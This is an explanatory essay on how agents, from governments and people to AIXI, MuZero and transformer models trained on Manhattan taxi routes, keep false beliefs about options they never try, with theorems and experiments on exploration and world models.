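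In a two-player game, a self-confirming equilibrium leads to the same visible behaviour as some Nash equilibrium if each player acts on a single set of beliefs and is right about any chance events. With three players, the behaviour can differ. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss a game in which either of two players can give a third player the chance to move. The first holds back because he expects the third to go right, and the second holds back because she expects the third to go left. They can't both be correct, but the third player never moves, so neither finds out. In a Nash equilibrium, they would have to agree about what the third player would do, and then one of them would no longer want to hold back.

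Sometimes the players can correct a false belief by reasoning, without testing it. If they know what the third player wants, they may be able to work out what that player would do. The woman at the urn can't do the same, because the urn has no aims that would let her deduce its contents.

### False beliefs about economic policy

Governments also see only the results of the policies they choose. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) compare two ways this can mislead them.

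In one of their examples, a peasant can plant corn that grows into four units. The ruler has promised to take one unit in peacetime and all four in a war, and since war is no more likely than peace, planting is still worthwhile. An adviser sees in the records that low taxes bring in one unit and high taxes four, and recommends high taxes all the time. The peasant then stops planting, and revenue drops to zero. The adviser wrongly assumed that the peasant would keep planting under the new policy, a kind of mistake that the economist Robert Lucas drew attention to in the 1970s. It can be very expensive, but the ruler discovers it when revenue falls.

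A false belief that *stops* a government from trying a good policy can last much longer. Suppose a government scores 2 points for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. Unemployment will be low whatever it does, so it could score 3. But it believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, for a score of only 1, so it chooses high inflation and scores 2. (Fudenberg and Levine give the score for high inflation as 1, but 2 follows from their payoffs.) The government sees the low unemployment it expected and never tests its belief about low inflation.

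This is a simplified version of a model by Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha, who argue that such a trap cannot by itself explain either the acceleration of American inflation in the 1970s or its dramatic fall in the 1980s. Their fuller model, in which accumulating data can correct the government's mistake, explains many of the details. Real economies produce some information about untried policies by accident, so a false belief may gradually disappear even if nobody sets out to test it.

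But limited evidence can also reinforce a false belief. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves all its money to the other. The agency concludes that a country without monopolies gets no investment. If both countries refused at once, the investor would have no better option and would invest in both, raising total welfare per country from 3 to 4. Only this larger experiment would refute the agency's belief, since every small one supports it. Battigalli and colleagues see no easy solution, because large social experiments can have huge costs and small ones may not show what would happen on a larger scale.

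Fudenberg and Levine also simulated how long such mistakes last. An agent chooses between an old policy with a known payoff of 0 and a new one that yields 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. In one case the new policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but the agent starts out expecting 40 per cent. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 never tries the new policy, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 uses it about half the time, weighting earlier rounds more heavily as the agent does. The figure isn't higher because some agents have bad luck in their first few trials and give up on the new policy for good.

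In another case, the new policy succeeds 75 per cent of the time, but the agent expects it to succeed only 25 per cent of the time. Even the more patient agent never tries it. The new policy is better than in the first case, but a possible gain affects the agent's choice only if the agent suspects it exists.

### People who see only the results of their own choices

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but it won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of learning the *hot stove effect*. In their theoretical model, anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't becomes biased against new or risky options.

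Suppose 100 people try a café that serves a good meal on six nights out of ten. About 40 of them have a bad first meal. If those 40 never go back, they will keep their low opinion, while the other 60 will return and gradually learn how good the café is. The average opinion ends up too low, although everyone judged fairly by what they had eaten. This bias arises only because the meals vary in quality, since one visit would be enough to judge a café that served the same meal every night.

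Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose an option less often, rather than never, when they think it is worse. They then collect less evidence about it, so they correct a low opinion more slowly than a high one.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias. Someone who has half forgotten the bad meal may try the café again. But they may also keep going back to a café that really is bad.

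In 2010 the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether one-sided experience also makes people too cynical about strangers. The experience is one-sided because you find out when someone you trusted cheats you, but usually not when someone you refused to trust would have been honest.

According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided whether to hand each person €7.50. If they did, the money would grow to €30, which the other person could share equally or keep. Trusting someone meant giving up €7.50 for a chance of €15, which is a good bet if more than half of people would share. The participants thought 52 per cent would, so trust looked barely worthwhile. But 80 per cent would have shared, which makes the expected return €12.

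Some participants learned what each person had decided only if they had trusted that person, as usually happens in life, while others always learned it. The second group raised their estimate to 71 per cent and handed over the money 70 per cent of the time. According to the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science website, they became less cynical than the first group and a third group that learned nothing. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not remove the cynicism.

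Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes another possible explanation, that people may underestimate how trustworthy others are because being cheated is worse than missing an opportunity. This could partly explain why the estimate stopped at 71 per cent and not 80. But it doesn't explain why people became more trusting when they received feedback about everyone. That result is good evidence that missing feedback helps to sustain cynicism, though it can't show how much of the cynicism missing feedback originally caused.

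One-sided feedback can also cost people more than the motives economists usually study. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, knowingly giving up money. Proposers also lose money when they don't make the most profitable offer, but they can only find this out by trying others. Fudenberg and Levine estimate from laboratory data that proposers' unknowing losses are three to five times as large as the known losses of those who reject offers. Participants typically play only about ten rounds, which gives them little reason to experiment.

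### The dogmatic prior

Most of these people and governments could have corrected their false beliefs with more patience or imagination. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even an ideal reasoner, which considers every possibility and never rules one out, may keep a false belief forever.

Their result concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer could run it exactly. AIXI considers every *environment* that a computer program could describe, where an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a nonzero initial credence to each environment. It then updates its credences on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

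AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. It need not learn what would follow from actions it doesn't take. (The same weakness appears in practice in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, whose learned model is less accurate about policies it never ran.)

Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* from any ordinary prior and any policy that a computer could follow, such as always driving along the main road. The dogmatic prior gives high credence to an environment that produces exactly the observations and rewards the ordinary prior predicts, for as long as the agent sticks to the policy. In that environment, the first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior divides the remaining credence among all the environments in the ordinary prior.

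While the agent follows the policy, evidence can't lower its credence in hell. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating credences, shifts credence from one hypothesis to another only if what the agent has just seen was more probable under one than under the other. Here the probabilities are identical at every step, so after a million uneventful mornings on the main road, the agent believes in hell as firmly as it did on the first. One trip down another street would show whether the belief is true, but the agent thinks the trip is too dangerous.

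Suppose an agent has credence 10/11 that departing from its usual policy leads to hell, where it gets 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. It expects slightly more than 0.1 from its usual policy. If it departs, it gets at most 1 even if the belief is false, so it expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, and does better by its own estimate to stay. The theorem generalizes this. For any ε above zero, there is a prior that makes the agent follow the chosen policy as long as that policy's expected value under the ordinary prior stays above ε.

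The argument assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which makes a reward of 0 forever the worst possible outcome and limits what the agent could gain by abandoning its present policy. It also assumes that the expected value of that policy is above ε. If the value falls to ε or below, the agent has little to lose and may try something else.

The theorem assumes much less about the prior. It requires only that every computable environment get some credence above zero and that the credences add up to no more than 1. Because it allows such a wide range of priors, it doesn't show that a real AI is likely to be dogmatic. Nobody has a reason to start out believing in hell, and Leike and Hutter think such priors should count as unnatural, though they report that nobody has yet found a natural prior that everyone could use instead. They do show that giving every computable environment some credence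 and updating correctly on all the evidence isn't enough to correct an off-path belief.

The prior needn't be extreme if the agent is already doing well. In the calculation above, leaving is worth at most 1 minus the agent's credence in hell, so an agent whose current policy is worth 0.9 will stay put if that credence is above 0.1.

An agent with a dogmatic prior can also do badly forever without its rewards falling low enough to make it abandon its policy. Leike and Hutter imagine an agent that has to predict a string of zeros and ones, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that is right only a third of the time, although tossing a coin would be right half the time.

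Patience doesn't help here as it did with options A and B. A failed trial of B means one bad round, which matters less the more an agent cares about the future, but hell lasts forever, so a patient agent has just as much reason to fear it. Leike and Hutter note, however, that an agent will learn to act as well as possible if it considers only a certain class of environments in which no mistake is permanent and looks further and further ahead as time passes.

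### What exploration costs

The obvious remedy is to make an agent *explore*, or try actions that don't currently look best. One method is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its credences and draws again.

With options A and B, the agent would draw "B pays 1" about one time in ten. It would then try B, find that the hypothesis was right and keep choosing B. The parcel robot would draw "the alley is open" on about one morning in twenty, so it would have about a 95 per cent chance of trying the alley within 60 mornings. Even the believer in hell would act on some other hypothesis about once in eleven draws.

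Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling works in a very wide range of environments. As long as the agent gives the true environment some credence, the expected difference between how well it does and how well it could do shrinks towards zero, though they do not say how fast.

However, the theorem compares the agent with the best it could do *from where it is now*. If the robot tries an unfamiliar ramp and drives into the canal, it may soon be doing as well as it can from there, which meets the theorem's standard for success. To show that the agent also does well compared with one that knew the truth from the start, Leike and colleagues have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls exploration "costly and dangerous"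 because it gives up rewards the agent could have now and may lead it into a trap.

The danger extends beyond Thompson sampling. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that any agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every environment will explore until something destroys or incapacitates it. Such an agent can never rule out that some untried series of actions is better, so it eventually has to try them all. AIXI doesn't have this guarantee, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The paper calls that reasonable, which seems right to me. An agent that refuses to explore will keep some false beliefs about what it avoids, but some of those things really are dangerous, and it can't always find out which without trying them.

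*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that leaves the risk of exploring to trusted mentors, which could be people or other AI systems. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for large negative ones. Once it has become used to good rewards, it avoids anything new, because its prior allows for a loss much larger than any possible gain. This is much like the dogmatic prior, except that the designers make the agent avoid new actions on purpose.

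To stop the agent from getting stuck, the program gives control to a mentor at random moments. The chance of this in round t is 1 divided by the cube root of t, or 10 per cent in round 1,000 and 1 per cent in round 1,000,000. A mentor also takes over whenever the agent expects things to go badly. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will eventually do at least about as well as its best mentor in almost every round. They also prove that certain simple kinds of event will never happen for the first time while the agent is choosing for itself.

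The drawback is that the agent depends on its mentors to test the options it avoids. If one of them drives through the market alley, the robot will learn that it is open and can use it from then on. If they all take the main road, the proof does not guarantee that the robot will ever find out.

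## How much of a capable AI's world model would go untested?

We happen to know of three mistakes in the parcel robot's map. Its makers might reasonably ask how much of the rest will never be tested. The answer depends on how we count beliefs and what we accept as a test, so there is no single number.

Beliefs are hard to count because they have no natural unit. The map's entry for Mill Lane could be one belief about a street or a dozen beliefs about its junctions, and each of these implies endless others. We can count *bits* instead, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits if there are about 500 possible years, because nine halvings narrow 500 possibilities down to one. But a bit count doesn't distinguish a misprint from a law of physics.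 *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that counts only the structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. This is closer to what we mean by knowledge, but it doesn't show which parts of that structure any choice will depend on.

The choice of tests probably makes a bigger difference, because far more of the map goes untested if only deliveries can correct it than if camera images can too. We can get definite numbers only by fixing a set of tasks and asking how much a world model could change without affecting any of their results.

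### Different models with the same results

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for agents that plan. They assume that the world has S states and that the agent can take any of A actions in each. For each action in each state, a world model gives the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state.

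To plan, the agent gives every state a score for how good it is to be there. It then improves the scores with the Bellman update, which sets each state's score to the reward the agent expects from its next move plus the discount factor times the average score of the states it may move to. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if the update gives the same results with either model for every policy and function in those sets.

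Suppose the robot may end up in any of three streets when it leaves the depot, and the streets have scores of 0, 5 and 10 for today's delivery. The true probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the average score is 5. A model with probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also gives an average of 5. It wrongly rules out the most likely street, but this doesn't affect the robot's plans for today. If the streets have scores of 10, 0 and 0 for tomorrow's delivery, the true average is 2 but the false model gives 5, so the mistake can now affect the robot's plans.

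Now take a world with 10 states and 3 actions, and assume that the agent already knows the rewards. There are 30 pairs of a state and an action, and each pair has 10 probabilities that must add up to 1. Nine of them can vary freely, so the whole model has 270 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that if an agent uses m independent policies and k independent scoring functions, the models it can't distinguish from the true one can vary in at most

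S(SA − mk)

free numbers. Policies are independent here if in no state is one of them a weighted combination of the others, and functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others.

| Independent policies (m) | Independent functions (k) | Free numbers left untested, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 | 5 | 150 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |

The bound is loose. With no policies or functions, it gives 300, although the model has only 270 free numbers, because it doesn't account for probabilities adding up to 1. We can work out the first row exactly if the policy always takes the same action in a given state. The policy then tests 10 of the 30 state-action pairs. The other 20 have nine free numbers each, so 180 numbers remain untested. These are the agent's off-path beliefs, such as the robot's belief about the market alley.

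The second row describes something more like the statue. The 10 states could be five places, each with a lamp in the main square that is either on or off. The lamp has no effect on deliveries, so every delivery gives a place the same score whether the lamp is on or off. Deliveries can therefore supply at most five independent functions, however many the robot makes. For each of the 30 pairs, the robot's model has to give the right chance of reaching each place, but it can give any chance that the lamp will be on when the robot gets there. That makes five untested numbers for each pair, or 150 in all, if any move could end in any of the places.

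More work of the same kind doesn't expose new errors in the model. Grimm and colleagues show that a function adds no new test if it is a weighted sum of functions the agent already uses. A robot could therefore make a million deliveries and learn no more about its mistakes than it did from the first few.

In a follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues show that many mistakes can remain even if the agent considers every possible policy. They require a model to be right only about the long-run reward that each policy would earn. Many different models may meet this requirement, and planning with any of them leads to the best possible policy. If part of the world never affects rewards, as with the lamp, a model can be wrong about it in any way and still meet the requirement.

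They consider this an advantage, because an agent can't represent the whole world and shouldn't waste memory on things that make no difference. The 2020 paper also proves that when a model is too small to represent everything, the version that best predicts the world may get values wrong that another version of the same size gets right. Engineers therefore sometimes have a good reason to build agents with idle errors, but only while the agent's job stays the same. If someone asks the robot to report broken lamps, all 150 numbers may begin to matter.

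### How an agent's choices reveal its model

The argument also works in reverse. *General agents contain world models* examines which mistakes an agent can't have made if it does well at a wide range of goals, rather than which mistakes a set of tasks would leave uncorrected.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, fixed rules, and a way to get from any state to any other. Each goal is a series of steps, such as reaching the depot and then the bridge, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest series. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

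We can find out how likely an agent takes an event to be by asking it to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot has a 0.7 chance of getting up an icy ramp on each try. We tell it to try 20 times, and to start by either flashing its lights or sounding its horn. It meets the goal if it flashes its lights and gets up the ramp at most 13 times, or if it sounds its horn and gets up more than 13 times. The horn gives it a 61 per cent chance of meeting the goal, so a robot that acts as well as possible will sound the horn. If we raise the cut-off to 14, the lights become the better choice, at 58 per cent. The switch at 14 out of 20 shows that the robot acts as though its chance on the ramp is about 0.7.

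A less than perfect agent may switch in a slightly different place, so the result is approximate. If p is the true probability, then

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,000. In the proof, recovering any one probability requires the agent to do well at only n of these either-or goals.

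The same procedure can also find mistakes. If we assume that the agent's choices are nearly the best *according to its own model*, the procedure returns that model, including its errors. It would show, for example, that the parcel robot thinks the market alley is closed.

In February 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent can do at least half as well as the best agent by tossing a coin between the horn and the lights, and that choice reveals nothing about its world model.

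It also found simpler bets that work for agents that don't randomize. Suppose a robot has a 0.3 chance of getting up the ramp on each attempt, and it can bet either that its next attempt will succeed or that its next three will all fail. Three failures have a probability of 0.34, so it should bet on those. Four failures have a probability of only 0.24, so if the bet were on four instead of three, it should choose success. If the robot bets perfectly, these two choices show that it estimates its chance of success at between about 0.28 and 0.32.

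The extension to agents that see only part of their surroundings is more surprising, because it applies even to a robot with no working sensors. The goals in the proof concern the real state of the world, which the robot may be unable to see, so it may meet a goal without finding out. After the robot has chosen a bet, moving at random works as well as anything else, so it only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed.

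This no longer works if the goals concern only what the agent observes. A robot that always gets the same sensor reading can then do as well as possible while knowing nothing about the world. Real training is probably closer to this case, because developers can only reward results that they or their instruments can detect. If two situations always look the same to the agent and its trainers, the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to tell them apart.

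### What the theorems leave out

The original theorem covers every transition between states, but only because it assumes that the agent does well at goals involving all of them. If no goal involves the lamp, nothing guarantees that the agent is right about it. The statue's date isn't a transition, so a perfect model of how the city responds to the robot could still have the date wrong or leave it out.

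The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001. For goals of depth 100 and a δ of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.005, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the guarantee. To reduce the permitted error to a tenth of the event's probability, the agent would need to handle goals of depth 222,000. The paper acknowledges that agents need not learn some unlikely transitions. This matters more for an agent that deals with very large losses, because even a tiny probability of such a loss may be enough to change its decision.

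The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover accidents that the agent can't undo. If the robot drives into the canal and can't get out, for example, that assumption is false. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to think that an agent's beliefs about permanent damage are accurate.

It also does not cover agents that care only about the result of their next move. A second theorem in the paper shows that even perfect performance at such goals puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities. If the robot takes the ramp instead of the stairs, we learn that the ramp is more likely to work, but not how likely.

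False beliefs about causes can also escape correction. If a broken traffic light and a queue of cars appear together, a robot may be able to predict what happens next without knowing which caused the other. The difference may not matter while the robot plans routes through the city as it is, but it does if someone repairs the light and the robot has to predict whether the queue will clear. A 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, summarized in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), shows that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Acting in varied environments can therefore test beliefs that pursuing varied goals in one environment would not.

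*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds that the probabilities generally don't determine what *would have* happened. The robot may know how often the bridge gets blocked without knowing whether yesterday's late parcel would have arrived on time if it had gone over the bridge.

The theorem requires an agent to do well at every goal, which no real agent is likely to do. *General agents contain world models* tests trained agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and they improved with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average.

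Good average accuracy can still hide a serious mistake in one place. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent doesn't meet the condition for all the goals in question, someone can construct a false model under which the same behaviour would meet it. In that case, we can't tell from the agent's choices alone whether each of its beliefs is right. A good delivery record therefore doesn't show that every street on the parcel robot's map is correct.

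### How much feedback does a model get?

For language models, we can make a rougher comparison between how much feedback a model gets and how much it can store. Most of the feedback comes from pretraining. Developers then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

These methods supply very different amounts of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that it takes about 16 bits to pick one token out of 100,000. Once a model knows a language well, the next token is fairly predictable, so it supplies only about 3 bits. A task that the model either passes or fails supplies at most one bit, even if the model writes between 10,000 and a million tokens before it is graded. The result supplies a full bit only if the model had an even chance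 of success. For a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the average is about 0.47 bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They trained small models similar to OpenAI's GPT series on random sequences, which have no general patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. As the researchers added more sequences, the amount each model had memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network).

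The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter in a small add-on to an existing network. These differences are too small to affect the comparison much.

According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article about cheaper ways to fine-tune models, the leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens. It also works out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained to reason by RL, went through about 5.3 million attempts. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, these figures give:

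| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Storage, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 trillion |
| Feedback from pretraining, at 3 bits per token | up to 60 trillion |
| Feedback from as much RL as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had, at 1 bit per attempt | up to 5.3 million |

Pretraining could fill the model's storage about 17 times. The RL supplies fewer than two bits for every million bits the model could store. Companies have probably used much more RL since then, but even a billion attempts would supply fewer than 300 bits per million. If passing or failing tasks were the only test of a model's beliefs, nearly all of what the model stores would go untested.

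These are upper limits, and much of the feedback in pretraining is repetitive. Thousands of sentences test whether dropped things fall, while perhaps two mention the sculptor of a particular statue. The pass-or-fail figure also omits the error messages and search results that a model often reads while it works on a task. These can correct a belief for the rest of that task, but they don't change the network unless the developers train on them.

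A few bits can still change a model's behaviour a great deal if they concern the right thing. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to adjust 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in a model with billions of parameters. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same number of parameters to imitate written solutions raised the score to only 83 per cent.

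*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, argues that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining don't. The exact words of most sentences are noise if we want the model to solve mathematics problems, but we need them to correct idle beliefs. A passing remark about a statue in a travel diary may be the only thing that ever pushes a model towards the right date.

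The essay adds that RL can't teach a model much from scratch and changes it only a little after pretraining. So most of what a language model believes about the world probably comes from text, and later tasks test little of it. Learning from text helps with off-path beliefs, because the text describes what happened to millions of people who made different choices. If someone walks down the market alley and writes that it has reopened, a model can learn this from their account. The parcel robot learns only from its own deliveries, so it would have to enter the alley itself to find out.

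### Which parts would wider tasks test?

Widening the range of tasks should help most with general knowledge. Arithmetic, physics and people's ordinary habits matter to so many tasks that a serious mistake about them is likely to show up somewhere. Limited storage also helps. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, the text contains about 1,600 times as much information as the model could hold. They found that once text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorizes fewer details of individual passages and relies more on patterns that many passages share. Those patterns are tested each time they recur.

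Beliefs about particular things get much less help. Li tested models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Accuracy increased by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters grew tenfold. Li did not detect that newer models could recall more rare facts than older models of the same size, even though training methods had improved. His explanation is that better methods can make skills more compact, but each unconnected fact still takes up its own space.

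Li thinks each model has a rough cut-off for how common a fact must be before the model stores it. Below the cut-off, a model has no settled belief. The beliefs most likely to be false and stay false are probably those just above it, which the model has learned from a handful of texts. A larger model has a lower cut-off, so it should have more beliefs of this kind. It may therefore have more false beliefs that almost nothing tests than a smaller model does, even if its general knowledge is better.

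A wider range of tasks will eventually reach many beliefs that are idle so far, as the first canal parcel reaches Mill Lane. Testing off-path beliefs also requires the agent to act in different ways. In the world with 10 states and 3 actions, going from five independent functions to ten lowers the bound by 50 if the agent always follows one policy, and by 150 if it uses three independent policies. An agent that does many new jobs in its usual way will therefore learn much less about the options it avoids.

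Beliefs that never guide any action become rarer as an agent takes on more kinds of work, and there may be almost none left once it answers questions from the public. But a tourist who asks the robot for the statue's date will usually believe the answer. If the robot's makers reward it for satisfied tourists, it will get the same reward for answering 1880 as for answering 1925. The belief now guides an action, but it remains untested until someone checks the date and tells the robot.

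## What do experiments on AI systems show about untested and unused beliefs?

The parcel robot's mistake about Mill Lane will show up when it needs the street. Researchers have tested a similar situation with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained models to give directions, checked that the directions were good, and then forced detours onto streets the models would not have picked.

### Taxi routes and detours

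In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. They then trained *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn without showing the models the map.

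The models learned to navigate well. When the researchers asked for directions between places that had not appeared together in training, 96 to 99 per cent of the routes were valid, meaning they used only real streets and ended at the destination. One model trained only on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

A model can make legal moves with little information about the game, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

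To see what the taxi models had learned, the researchers drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from a model trained on random walks through the city. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors can't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

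The parcel robot's map has a single entry for each street, but a transformer doesn't have to store a city that way. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that reached the same corner on the way to the same destination. The same turns are possible from that corner whichever way the taxi came, but the random-walk model treated the two routes alike only about half the time. The models trained on shortest routes did so at most 10 per cent of the time. In effect, what a model believed about a corner depended on the route taken to reach it.

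None of this would have affected a passenger on an ordinary ride. The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal one and let the model continue from there. In one version of the test they chose the new turn at random, and in the other they chose the legal turn to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. The destination could always still be reached. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

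| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest | least likely | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | least likely | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | least likely | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

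The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about a third of trips should include at least one. About a third of this model's routes failed, so it seems that a single detour was usually enough to make the model send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist. Its mistakes about such streets had caused no failures until a route depended on them.

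The model trained on random walks handled detours much better. Random walks include many turns that a driver heading for a destination wouldn't take, so the training data show where those turns lead. The random-walk model also had much more data, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest-route model, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The model trained on routes with varied traffic had 1.7 billion tokens and a network the same size as the random-walk model's, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model.

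Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model that had learned from championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while one that had learned from artificially generated games played on almost perfectly. Good players avoid bad moves, so records of their games contain little about what happens after one. An AI that learns by imitating experts may therefore hold its least reliable beliefs about what happens after a blunder.

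### Can better training repair the map?

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the taxi test with the same random-walk routes but trained for six passes through the data instead of one. When random detours replaced 75 per cent of its turns, an ordinary transformer gave valid routes 85 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in the earlier study. Short training therefore probably caused some of the original weakness.

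They also tried a different training method, *next-latent prediction*. An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier turn when it predicts the next one, so it never has to work out the taxi's location and store it. In next-latent prediction, the network must also predict its own next internal state, using only its present state and the turn the taxi has just taken. It can do this well only if its present state already contains everything that matters about the route so far, which for a taxi is the current corner and the destination.

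With this method, 95 per cent of routes remained valid after the detours. The model also treated two routes to the same corner alike 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the ordinary transformer. Its implied map still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly affected small areas.

The new method used the same routes, so it gave the model no extra information about Manhattan. It improved the model's beliefs about unfamiliar situations by changing how the model organized what it had already seen. This supports the idea that tested beliefs can help keep untested ones accurate if the same machinery produces both. Teoh and colleagues compare the ordinary transformer to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the solar system. Ptolemy's system predicted well what people would see in the sky, but it implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close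 to the Earth as at other times. Copernicus's simpler system gave accurate predictions that held beyond the view from Earth.

A model can also cope with detours without a coherent map. Teoh and colleagues trained another model to predict eight turns ahead instead of one. It also gave valid routes 95 per cent of the time under detours, but it was no better than the ordinary transformer at recognizing that two routes had reached the same corner. So even a model that passes the detour test may have contradictory beliefs about the city, which another task could expose.

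### Planning beyond familiar moves

The taxi models learned from routes that researchers had prepared. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns from its own play, so its choices determine which of its beliefs are tested. It also learns to predict only what it needs for choosing moves, such as rewards, rather than the next screen, in line with the principle of value equivalence.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained copies of MuZero on three simple games and compared its model's predictions with what happened in the real games. One game was Cart Pole, in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. For each of the 256 possible sequences of eight pushes, the researchers measured the difference between the total reward the model predicted and the reward that would actually follow.

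In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, MuZero's prediction error tended to be larger for sequences it was less likely to play. Even for its own style of play, its predictions got worse as it looked further ahead. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, its model from early in training was also badly wrong about the better strategies that the same copy of MuZero learned later.

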